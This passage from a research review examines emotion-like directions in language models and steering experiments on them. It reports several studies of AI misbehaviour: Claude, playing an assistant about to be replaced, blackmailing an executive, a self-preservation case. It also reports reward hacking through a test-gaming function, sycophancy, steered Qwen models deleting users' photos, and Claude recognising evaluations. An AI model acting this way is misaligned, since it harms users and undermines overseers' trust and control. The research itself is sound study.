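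Zhang and Zhong link the persistence of anger and fear to the calming, explanatory or sympathetic tone of the replies. The models rarely answered anger with anger; Qwen3-4B did so for only 18% of angry messages. The probe was therefore doing more than detecting replies in the same mood, but it could have learned which kinds of reply usually follow an angry message.

A simple control is to give the model the reply without the user's message. If a probe still identified the user's emotion as well as before, the words of the reply would be enough to explain the result. Sofroniew and colleagues' marriage prompts avoid this problem because their later words are identical, but the prompts cover only a sentence or two.

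The labels also limit the conclusions. The language model Qwen3-32B assigned them, and some are questionable. For instance, the paper's example of a sad message is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" The seven categories don't cover guilt or shame. Every conversation had one message and one reply, so the study can't show whether an emotion lasts after the subject changes.

### Hidden emotion and "deflection"

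A lasting state would be easiest to recognise when someone is hiding it. For one set of experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. In one dialogue, Cameron has been passed over for promotion again and privately feels desperate, but calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. They used 15 emotions, which gave 210 combinations of felt and displayed emotion, with 100 dialogues for each.

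Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the hidden states on the character's words for each felt emotion, expecting to find directions for private anger or private desperation. The resulting vectors responded more specifically to what the researchers call emotion deflection, where the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. For example, the "anger" vector was active when people said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well be angry.

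Deflected anger and openly expressed anger had very different vectors. After the researchers removed nearly everything the deflection vectors shared with the story-based ones, the deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length. That number alone means little, because the researchers removed only a few hundred directions from a space with thousands of dimensions, so even a random vector would keep most of its length. The more informative result is that the remaining vectors still favoured words for the hidden emotion and responded to text in which someone was not expressing it.

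Steering also distinguished deflecting an emotion from not having it. In one prompt, David's grandmother has died and a friend asks how to help. Claude normally had him say that he felt lost without her. With the vector for deflected sadness added, he said "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." With the ordinary sadness vector subtracted, he said he was "really excited". The anger example was less clear, because David said he was "just so hurt" rather than denying his feelings about his wife's affair.

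The deflection vectors sometimes responded to Claude's own replies. When users insulted Claude, it answered calmly, and the reading for deflected anger rose while the reading for ordinary anger did not. When users described cruelty to other people, Claude openly disapproved, and the reading for deflected anger stayed low. The vector may only register a calm reply in a situation where many people would be angry, so these readings don't establish that Claude was hiding anger from rude users. Adding deflection vectors also had little or no effect on how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a safety test, though one would expect an effect if the vectors represented real but concealed anger.

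The vectors have other problems. Those for positive emotions were hard to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide happiness. The vectors also responded to some strongly positive prompts, such as praise for Claude, and the researchers could not explain why.

There seems to be no independent test of whether a model's hidden states represent emotions that a speaker is hiding. Such a test would need people with different feelings to say the same words. For example, a woman might tell her friend "Don't worry, it's fine" because she is hiding her guilt, because she has already made amends and feels relieved, or because she never cared. If a reading of the hidden states distinguished these cases when the wording and the amount of earlier emotional language were the same, it would be tracking what she feels and not just how she sounds.

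## Testing pain against its near neighbours

A vector named after a state may instead respond to something that usually comes with that state. Texts about pain are unpleasant and often intense, and many of them describe injuries. If a researcher compares them only with neutral texts, the resulting "pain" vector could measure any of these properties rather than pain.

Matched control texts help to rule out pain's near neighbours. Each control shares a property with the texts about pain but contains no pain. For example, a report of a tax rise is unpleasant, a description of a roller-coaster ride is intense, and an account of an operation under anaesthetic involves an injury. If the vector gives high readings for one of these, it is probably measuring the shared property.

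### Removing the emotion words

The simplest control is for the name of the emotion. A probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short English texts for telling the two apart. Of the texts, 192 describe situations meant to evoke one of eight emotions, including rage, terror and grief, without using a word for it.

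Each of the 192 emotional texts has a neutral partner with the same characters and setting and a similar length. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals, while in the neutral version the balance has grown. The set also contains 48 milder texts, to check whether a probe's reading rises with intensity. Another 48 texts are vivid descriptions without human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass, to check whether the probe is detecting rich detail instead of emotion.

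The published results come from an earlier set of 96 emotional texts, each paired with a neutral one. Keeman (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models on this set in *Whether, Not Which*. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen text of another. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Probes separated emotional from neutral texts with an AUC of 1.000 in all six models. AUC for telling the eight emotions apart was 1 to 7% lower without emotion words, with the largest drops in the smallest models.

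The models can therefore distinguish these texts without emotion words. But the two texts in each pair describe different events, so their wording differs too. A simple sentiment word list also separated the emotional texts in the larger set from their partners, helped by words such as "death" and "died". The perfect scores appeared in early layers, so the probes may have relied partly on words about misfortune.

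It is also uncertain how clearly the texts convey the intended emotions. A classifier trained on GoEmotions identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this as evidence that the wording does not reveal the emotion. But the classifier had seven categories for eight emotions, and the validation used no human raters, so it doesn't show how often people would identify the intended emotion.

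No independent study appears to have used the larger set to check emotion vectors. The set's eight emotions also don't include guilt, shame or pain, so it can't show whether a vector separates any of these from its closest neighbours.

### Five kinds of pain and the controls

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, use the neighbours themselves as controls. Their definition of pain is broad. It covers physical pain, grief and loss, social pain such as humiliation, "moral injury" from being forced to act against one's values, and "cognitive" pain from confusion or repeated failure. They wrote short sentences about each kind and compared them with these controls:

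| Control | Content | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threats without harm | A signal for danger |
| Negative emotion | Mainly anger and disgust | General unpleasantness |
| Negative world state | Decay, taxes | Bad news |
| Bodily sensation | Sunlight on the skin | A signal for bodies |
| Neutral | A train entering a station | Features of any short sentence |
| Arousal (added later) | Intense positive experiences | Intensity |
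| Numbness (added later) | Injuries without felt pain | A signal for injury |
| Sadness (added later) | Low mood without pain or injury | A signal for sadness |

To build the pain vector, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the first five controls from the average for the five kinds of pain. They then removed the directions that explained half the variance in the control sentences, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had cleaned their emotion vectors. They did this for 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families.

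The vector separated pain from the first five controls with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 for naturally worded sentences and 0.87 to 0.98 for sentences built from a rigid template. Scores on held-out sentences were similar, at 0.91 to 1.00 and 0.85 to 0.94 respectively. Results were about the same for small and large models, and for base and instruction-tuned models.

New Atlas' *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* points out that people describe an injury differently from the threat of one, so a model should be expected to score well at separating pain from fear. To test how much the words alone explain, Tagliabue and colleagues built the same vector from static word embeddings, which ignore context. These reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences.

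The numbness sentences are a harder test because they describe injuries much as the pain sentences do. In every model, they scored well below the pain sentences but above the other controls. The vector therefore responds partly to injury, but felt pain raises the score much further.

### Why pain looks unrelated to fear

The pain vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with the fear vector and 0.21 with the negative-emotion vector. These values suggest that pain has little in common with either, but, as with Jeong's vectors, they depend heavily on what the researchers subtracted.

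The measured similarity between pain and fear can change with the method even when the model stays the same. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, one for unpleasantness and one for something specific to pain. Pain averages (6, 4), fear (6, 0) and neutral text (0, 0). Measured from neutral text, pain and fear have a cosine similarity of 0.83. If pain is instead measured from the average of the two controls, fear and neutral text, which is (3, 0), it becomes (3, 4) and the similarity falls to 0.60. The controls differ only in the first number, so the cleaning step removes that number and leaves (0, 4), which is at a right angle to fear.

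The real vectors behaved similarly. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every state relative to neutral text, the cosine similarity between pain and fear rose to 0.58, and between pain and negative emotion to 0.77, which is higher than the 0.66 between fear and negative emotion. A low cosine therefore shows that the researchers removed most of what pain shares with its neighbours, not that it shared little with them to begin with.

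The remaining vector is not just noise, because the natural and template sentences produced fairly similar vectors, with a cosine of 0.61. But it may not be specific to pain. Its similarity with sadness was 0.38, and sadness was not among the subtracted controls.

Guilt and shame could be a bigger problem because the study had no controls for either. The words the vector most favoured included "hurt", "shame", "guilt", "worthless" and "rejected". Humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure can all make people think badly of themselves, so a vector for low self-worth could pass many of these tests.

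### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

Tagliabue and colleagues wanted a signal for one's own pain, not just information about pain, so they wrote 420 short conversations. In some, a user insults the model, rejects its work or tries to make it doubt itself. In others, the user is grieving, abused or physically hurt. The table gives readings taken just before the model's reply, in standard deviations from each model's average over the 420 conversations. The readings for kind words come from a later set of 60 conversations.

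| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Kind words to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

The pain reading was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models, while the fear, negative emotion and sadness readings were higher on average for the user's suffering. This is good evidence that the vector measures more than unpleasantness. The word embeddings did not reproduce the difference.

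Some of the effect comes from simply addressing the model. Kind words raised the pain reading by 0.32 above neutral, about two-fifths of the rise for harm. The topics also differed, since none of the harm conversations involved grief or a broken arm. To control for wording, Tagliabue and colleagues changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This cut the pain reading's rise above neutral by about half, so the target of the insult matters as well as the words.

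However, the model may not have to be the target. In *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026), Berg said that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain". Nine days after that article, a revised version of the paper added a test with the roles reversed, so that the assistant said the hostile lines. The researchers read the hidden state just before the user's reply, and the pain reading was still 0.46. The reading also stayed almost the same when the model played a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot.

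These results would make sense if the vector represented the pain of whoever is about to speak, which would also be consistent with the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors in Claude. Tagliabue and colleagues say that their tests don't establish whose pain the vector represents, partly because the models may not have fully taken on the characters.

### What the models write under steering

The researchers then added the vector while models continued neutral prompts such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". As they increased its strength, the text in all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless, unloved and a failure, and eventually to repetition or nonsense.

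The text is less clearly about pain. Bodily language was almost absent, even with the vector from the template sentences, which favours words such as "burning". Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain is less relevant to a system without a body. Shame or despair would explain the text equally well. To distinguish pain from these states, researchers would need to steer the same prompts with vectors for shame and sadness and have judges compare the results without knowing which vector produced each one.

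Removing the pain directions left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that the models rarely expressed distress in these conversations, so there was little for the removal to change. Still, the experiment found no evidence that the replies depended on these directions.

### The button experiment

The best-known result comes from three Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers added the pain vector and had each model choose between two buttons. One would relieve its pain but delete the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other would do nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model chose deletion 55% of the time with the pain vector, 15% with random vectors of the same length and 0% with no added vector. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71%, 33% and 0%.

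The paper's title originally said that models "Act to Relieve It". Independent researchers reanalysed the released code and data, and one team, Allchin and colleagues, titled its replication *Steering, not relief-seeking* (2026). Tagliabue and colleagues ran further controls and now agree, and the current title says only that models "Act on It".

Three results from the 32-billion-parameter model changed the paper's interpretation. When steered with the pain vector, the model chose free relief 56% of the time if the alternative was a button that did nothing, compared with 86% without steering. It chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the button promised no relief, more often than when the button did promise relief. It was also more likely to press a harmful button again if the first press had not switched off the vector, but the same thing happened with random vectors.

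The researchers also compared pain with its neighbours, using vectors of equal length. The table shows how often the 32-billion-weight model chose the destructive option. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the photos or the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
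| Delete the photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

General disruption can't easily explain these choices. The pain vector left the model's accuracy on factual questions at 69%, and the model almost never chose to send the user a false answer. On each of four comparisons like these, at most five of 100 further random vectors matched the pain vector. The pain vector stood out less on the original buttons that promised relief, where 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it.

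Fear clearly differs from pain in the table, but sadness is harder to separate from it. Sadness produced many of the same choices as pain, except when the alternative was to turn on a lamp. The 72-billion-parameter model deleted the photos rather than do nothing 54% of the time under sadness and 51% under pain. The results also depend heavily on steering strength. At half the strength, the pain vector had little effect on most choices, and at one and a half times the strength, the choice depended on which button came first. Vectors of equal length may not be equally effective, so a fair comparison would test pain and sadness at several strengths.

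The choices may not express a preference either. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The vector may make the model more likely to pick the harmful description whichever question it is asked.

### What fine-tuning may have changed

Before the button experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,684 examples to stop it from answering that, as an AI, it doesn't feel pain. The examples did not mention buttons or pain. Without this training, the 72-billion-parameter model pressed a button in only about one trial in ten.

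Every condition used the same fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning alone can't explain why pain had a larger effect than fear or random vectors. But training a model to answer questions about its own states could have made it more sensitive to a vector associated with distress. The percentages may not apply to the public versions of Qwen, and the researchers have not tested the harmful choices in another model family.

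Steering may also push the vector far beyond its normal range. In 140 conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, the researchers offered the model the deletion button without adding any vector. The model never chose it in 560 trials, even though such conversations raise the pain reading.

A vector for general unpleasantness may fit what people expect of pain better than the pain vector does. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds one from the difference between positive and negative passages. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, OLMo-2 32B used a reset tool on 21 to 35% of turns when steered with a vector of this kind. With the pain vector, it used the tool on only 2 to 5% of turns, fewer than with a random vector. These figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against calling the vector "pain", since people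 and animals usually try to escape pain.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that the signal is pain. He thinks the models are more likely reproducing how people describe and react to pain, according to UA.News' *Signal resembling pain found in 25 AI models*. Tagliabue and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the vector makes the model play a character in pain, and they do not claim that the models feel anything.

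## What steering shows about behaviour

If two vectors represent different emotions, steering a model with one should lead to different behaviour, as well as different words, than steering it with the other. The pain and sadness vectors only partly passed this test, because they led the steered Qwen models to make many of the same choices. Sofroniew and colleagues ran similar experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for more familiar emotions. They measured Claude's preferences and how often it used blackmail, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users who held false beliefs.

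### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

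They also measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated while Claude processed each activity. Activities that strongly activated "blissful" tended to have high scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (r = −0.74). To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers added each of 35 vectors, one at a time, to the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

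On the standard Elo scale, a lead of D points gives this chance of winning:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If Claude would otherwise choose two activities equally often, a gain of 212 points for one would make Claude choose it 77% of the time, and a loss of 303 points would make Claude choose it 15% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). Steering would not produce this pattern if the vectors only marked attractive activities without affecting the choice.

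The experiment is less useful for separating similar emotions, because a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant could produce the same result. The vectors may also have changed how Claude interpreted the activities. For example, formatting data might seem like part of a hostile plan when the "hostile" vector is added to the words describing it.

The steering was also strong, at 0.5 times the typical length of a hidden state. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to a hidden state turns it by about 27 degrees. A strength of only 0.05, which turns it by about 3 degrees, was enough for the main blackmail results.

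### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone. These are the results for one scenario at a strength of 0.05:

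| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A shorter account by Sofroniew and colleagues gives 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper reports it for this one. In a separate analysis without steering, the researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings even before Claude began its reply.

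If the steering percentages also come from 50 runs each, the 95% interval is about 13% to 35% for the unsteered model and 58% to 83% for "desperate". Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between these two rates, but it could easily explain the one between 72% and 66%. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show whether the effect holds in other situations.

### Why valence alone does not explain the blackmail

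Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) is not enough by itself to drive Claude's behaviour. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, although a rule based only on valence would predict opposite effects. The table's results for "desperate", which is unpleasant, and "calm", which is pleasant, do fit the idea that unpleasant states make Claude behave badly.

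The result for "nervous" supports a stronger conclusion. Subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common, while subtracting "desperate" made it less common. Both emotions are unpleasant and agitated. Suppose that a vector's effect depended only on its coordinates on Russell's circle:

change in blackmail = a × valence + b × arousal

Two emotions with similar coordinates must have similar effects under this rule, whatever the values of a and b. "Nervous" and "desperate" have similar coordinates but had opposite effects, so the rule still fails when arousal is added.

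The transcripts suggest how desperation and nervousness might differ. Under "desperate" steering, Claude wrote that it was about to be destroyed and that Kyle was its only chance of survival. With "nervous" subtracted, it wrote confidently, expressed few moral reservations, and justified blackmail as "strategic excellence". Desperation may involve a judgement that no good options remain, whereas nervousness may include worry about doing something wrong. The two would then differ in their appraisals and their objects, but this interpretation comes from reading transcripts, and neither appraisals nor objects were measured.

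The blackmail rate is an incomplete measure, because a researcher who recorded only blackmail would count some runs as improvements even though Claude was no more restrained. When Claude was steered with the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, Claude angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strongly subtracting the "calm" vector often had the same result.

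The results for "happy" and "sad" have a simpler possible explanation. Blackmail takes several steps, since Claude has to notice the affair, connect it to the replacement and write a threat. Any sufficiently strong vector might interrupt that plan, whatever it represents. A measure from *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of how emotion vectors affect judgements of sentiment, helps to separate the two explanations:

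two-sided response = (result when adding the vector − result when subtracting it) / 2

Suppose adding the "happy" vector lowers blackmail from 22% to 8%. If subtracting it raises blackmail to 40%, the response (half the difference between the two steered rates) is −16 percentage points, so the vector's direction matters. If subtracting it also gives 8%, the response is zero, and disruption is the more likely cause of the drop.

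Disruption is a less natural explanation for a rise from 22% to 72%, but it is still possible. Random vectors sometimes made the Qwen models delete a user's photos in the button experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues' main blackmail results compare emotion vectors with one another and with the unsteered model, so they do not show how often a random vector of the same length would produce blackmail.

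The contrast between "desperate" and "nervous" is therefore the best evidence here for distinctions finer than valence and arousal. The researchers do not discuss the effects of guilt, shame or regret on blackmail, so this evidence does not cover those emotions.

### Cheating without emotional language

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for it with seven programming tasks whose requirements Claude could not meet honestly. In one, Claude had to add up lists of numbers, but the largest test allowed only 0.0001 seconds for 100,000 numbers. Python's built-in function took about five times as long.

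Claude could admit that the requirement was unrealistic or exploit a weakness in the tests. The numbers in each test list rose in equal steps, so a formula could find the total almost instantly. In one steered run, Claude wrote a function that checked only the first ten numbers for this pattern. If they fitted, it used the formula for the entire list. The function passed the tests but would give wrong totals for lists that broke the pattern after the tenth number.

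Across the seven tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time with it added at the same strength. For "calm", the rate was about 65% with it subtracted and about 10% with it added, again at a strength of 0.1. On the list task, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering. At a strength of 0.05, adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" raised this to 100%, and the opposite changes lowered it to zero.

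The two ways of increasing cheating affected the text differently. When the researchers subtracted "calm", Claude interrupted itself in capital letters and asked, "what if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" In the example where they added "desperate", it cheated just as readily, but its reasoning seemed composed and methodical, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect that they had increased a signal for desperation.

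This separates whether a state affects behaviour from whether the model expresses it, both of which a fine-grained account has to specify. It also limits what researchers can learn by scoring the emotional tone of steered text. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) tested eight emotions in three open models, with 80 scenarios per emotion, and found that the intended emotion became more prominent as steering grew stronger. Such a score would miss a model that cheats while sounding composed. A vector could also make a model sound desperate without making it more likely to cheat.

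### Flattery and harshness

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers tested it with users who made very unlikely claims, such as having painted a flood six months before it happened. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness.

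With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint scenes of hope. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly than usual. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, told the user they were having a mental breakdown and ordered them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. The pleasant emotions had largely similar effects in this test, as did the unpleasant ones, so valence explains most of the reported pattern. How finely we need to distinguish emotions depends on the behaviour we want to predict.

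The same vector can have both good and bad effects on Claude's conduct. Steering with "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a balance of emotions, or separating warmth from agreement, so that a model can disagree with users kindly.

### Control vectors and damage in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have to test the claims on other models. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an independent attempt to repeat the work on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that Anthropic did not release its code either.

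In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these tests. They suspected that models cheat because a task is going badly, which is related to desperation but not the same. They had models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a damaged backup. Some attempts went well and others badly. The instructions ruled out emotional words and statements about how the task was going, and no story involved cheating. They then subtracted the average for good attempts from the average for bad ones to get a "task badness" vector.

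They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests and told it not to change them. Without steering, it cheated in 97% of runs. The table shows what happened when they subtracted different vectors at a strength of 0.25:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
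| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

On a second task, Qwen cheated in 41% of runs. Adding desperation raised this to 83%, and adding task badness raised it to 87%. Desperation therefore affects cheating in a second model, and random disruption does not explain the effect. However, the vectors for nostalgia and difficulty also reduced cheating, so comparing 64% with 77% to 83% gives a better measure of the reduction specific to desperation than comparing it with 97%.

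Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues next split task badness into two parts, one they could build from 53 emotion vectors and the remainder. The emotional part most resembled "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and was most opposed to "content", "calm" and "peaceful". With both parts scaled to equal length, subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder lowered it to 70%.

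Subtracting a broad mixture of unpleasant emotions reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation alone. This weakens the case for fine distinctions in reward hacking, even though the blackmail results seem to require them. The researchers derived the mixture from stories about failing tasks, so other unpleasant emotions might not have the same effect. Subtracting "sad", "guilty" and "afraid" separately would show how much the choice of emotion matters.

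The same study shows how steering can appear to work by damaging the model. At a strength of 0.25, results on four general tests stayed within two percentage points of the original scores. At 0.5, Qwen never cheated, because it no longer recognised that it had a problem. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that a test had passed just after seeing that it had failed. Its score on a mathematics test also fell by 5.8 points.

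Claude's rates of zero came from much weaker steering, but they need the same scrutiny, because the steering may still have stopped Claude from recognising the threat to Alex or the failure of its code.

Steering can also produce larger changes than any that occur normally. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its unsteered reading for task badness rose by about 2.3% of the hidden state's length, roughly a tenth of the strength in the table. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that such natural changes probably account for only part of the cheating. A strength of 0.05 in Claude is closer to the size of these natural changes, but the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

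The effects varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut the use of a forbidden answer function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering both increased and decreased cheating on impossible programming tasks. But in a business task, neither task badness nor desperation affected how often Gemma copied a competitor's work. The instructions for that task did not clearly forbid copying, so the researchers suggest that the state drives cheating only when a model recognises it as cheating. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

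Other studies also give reasons to check steered models for damage. Jeong found that emotion steering in Qwen activated Chinese-language tokens. Choi and Weber steered text along a line between joy and anger, and three raters who did not know the condition all recognised the intended tone. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger became garbled profanity. Comparing two emotions at equal steering strength is therefore not always fair, since one may damage the model more.

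Selective effects are easier to establish on emotion words than on behaviour. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors to models that process images. Each vector raised the probability of its own emotion and, on average, lowered the probabilities of five others. Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors did not have this effect. No comparable results yet exist for behaviour, covering several similar emotions and several behaviours with the same controls for each.

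### Whether these states function as emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call the states behind these effects functional emotions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the states do not qualify as functional emotions. They ask whether Claude's states do what emotions do, which is to interpret situations flexibly and reorganise how the whole system works. They do not object that Claude lacks a body or consciousness. They accept that a language model could have emotions in principle, and that a group of people can have a collective emotion even though no single body contains it.

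They contrast the consistent vectors in Claude with evidence from brain imaging. A review of hundreds of studies found that particular emotions did not have consistent or specific patterns across brain regions, and later work found that the patterns vary between people and between occasions. One would expect the concept of fear to be more consistent, because a person can use it when reading about someone else's fear or remembering their own. Claude likewise uses the same vectors for users, fictional characters and the assistant. On this view, the researchers found Claude's concept of fear, not a state of being afraid.

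Averaging weakens this argument. Suppose fear of a dog produces the hidden state (4, 3) and fear of an exam produces (4, −3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.28, but their average is (4, 0), which looks like a single representation of fear. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged across 1,200 stories per emotion, so they would have obtained one vector for fear however much the individual cases varied. That vector cannot show that Claude represents every case of fear alike, so it does not establish a contrast with the brain.

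Goldenberg and Gross's second argument is harder to answer. When people become afraid, they attend more narrowly to the threat, decide faster and remember emotional details better. Anger makes them more inclined to confront someone, and guilt makes them more inclined to repair the harm. These changes happen together and last as long as the episode, and Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of the emotion rather than its consequences.

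In their view, Claude's vectors affect what it writes in the same way as any other feature of the context. A vector for French, for example, would make a model write in French, and nobody would say that the model was in a French state. If the "desperate" vector only makes desperate actions more likely, it may work the same way. The blackmail results show that the representation affects behaviour, but a concept of desperation could do that too.

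Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of this. They say that functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones, and that their vectors mostly track the current or upcoming words rather than a lasting state. They also expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating. They recommend reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts which influence behaviour. The remaining dispute is largely about whether that influence justifies the word "emotion".

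Goldenberg and Gross go beyond the evidence when they state that Claude's representations do not narrow attention or speed up decisions. The steering experiments measured what Claude chose and wrote, so they don't show whether either effect occurs. Goldenberg and Gross also attribute the rise from 22% to 72% to increasing "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, although the researchers steered with each vector separately.

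Goldenberg and Gross point out that a transformer performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, but the results of those operations can change. Attention depends on the hidden states, so adding a vector can alter which earlier words the model draws on. The model can also write more or less before it acts. Qwen gave up on honest solutions sooner when task badness was added. When it was subtracted, the runs that did not end in cheating kept trying honest solutions until they reached the limit. This resembles a change in persistence, although task badness is not a single emotion.

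The evidence on attention is weaker. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) found that models spread their attention more widely within excited or angry text and concentrated it more within sad or disgusted text. The wording of those texts also differed, so the emotion may not be the cause. Even if it is, the result doesn't show that anger changes how a model attends to anything other than the angry text itself.

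The evidence for lasting motivation is stronger. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, models wrote about two meaningless "zones" and then chose between them. In one version, the researchers added a valence vector while the model processed the passages about one zone, then switched it off before the choice. The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored keys and values differed. Positive steering still made the model favour that zone, with robust effects in five of the seven models tested. Vectors for size, speed and being indoors had smaller effects in those five.

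But the effect was about as large when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. Models also predicted that a person who had never been to either zone would prefer the positively steered one. Steering appears to have made the zone itself seem good or bad, which would give anyone a reason to choose or avoid it. The results therefore show a lasting effect of valence on choice, but they are not clear evidence of a lasting state in the model.

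### An experiment on reorganisation

Goldenberg and Gross would accept evidence that an emotion-like representation changes attention, processing speed and the type and likelihood of responses, and that these changes last. Researchers could look for this by creating the state in one setting and measuring its effects in an unrelated one.

The Iowa Gambling Task would be a suitable second setting. Players repeatedly draw cards from several decks and have to learn which ones lose money in the long run. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) summarises how emotions influence people's decisions. Arousal affects how long they take and how they trade speed against accuracy. Positive mood encourages intuitive choices, while negative mood encourages analysis. According to the paper, whether these patterns carry over to language-model agents is largely unexplored.

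Researchers could have an open model read a frightening, sad or neutral account and then play the game. They would record how it distributes attention between losses and gains, how much reasoning it writes before each draw, which losses it later recalls and how readily it avoids risk. They would then remove the fear direction while the model reads the frightening account and check whether all of these changes disappear together. In further runs, they would add vectors for fear, sadness and urgency, as well as random vectors, all adjusted to reduce general ability by the same amount. They would stop steering before the game begins.

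If steering with a fear vector caused a consistent set of changes that lasted after the steering stopped, and a sadness vector caused a different set, the model would meet most of Goldenberg and Gross's standard. If an "urgent" vector had the same effects as the fear vector, calling them fear would not help explain them. If the fear vector affected only what the model wrote about danger, Goldenberg and Gross's description of the vector as a concept would fit better.

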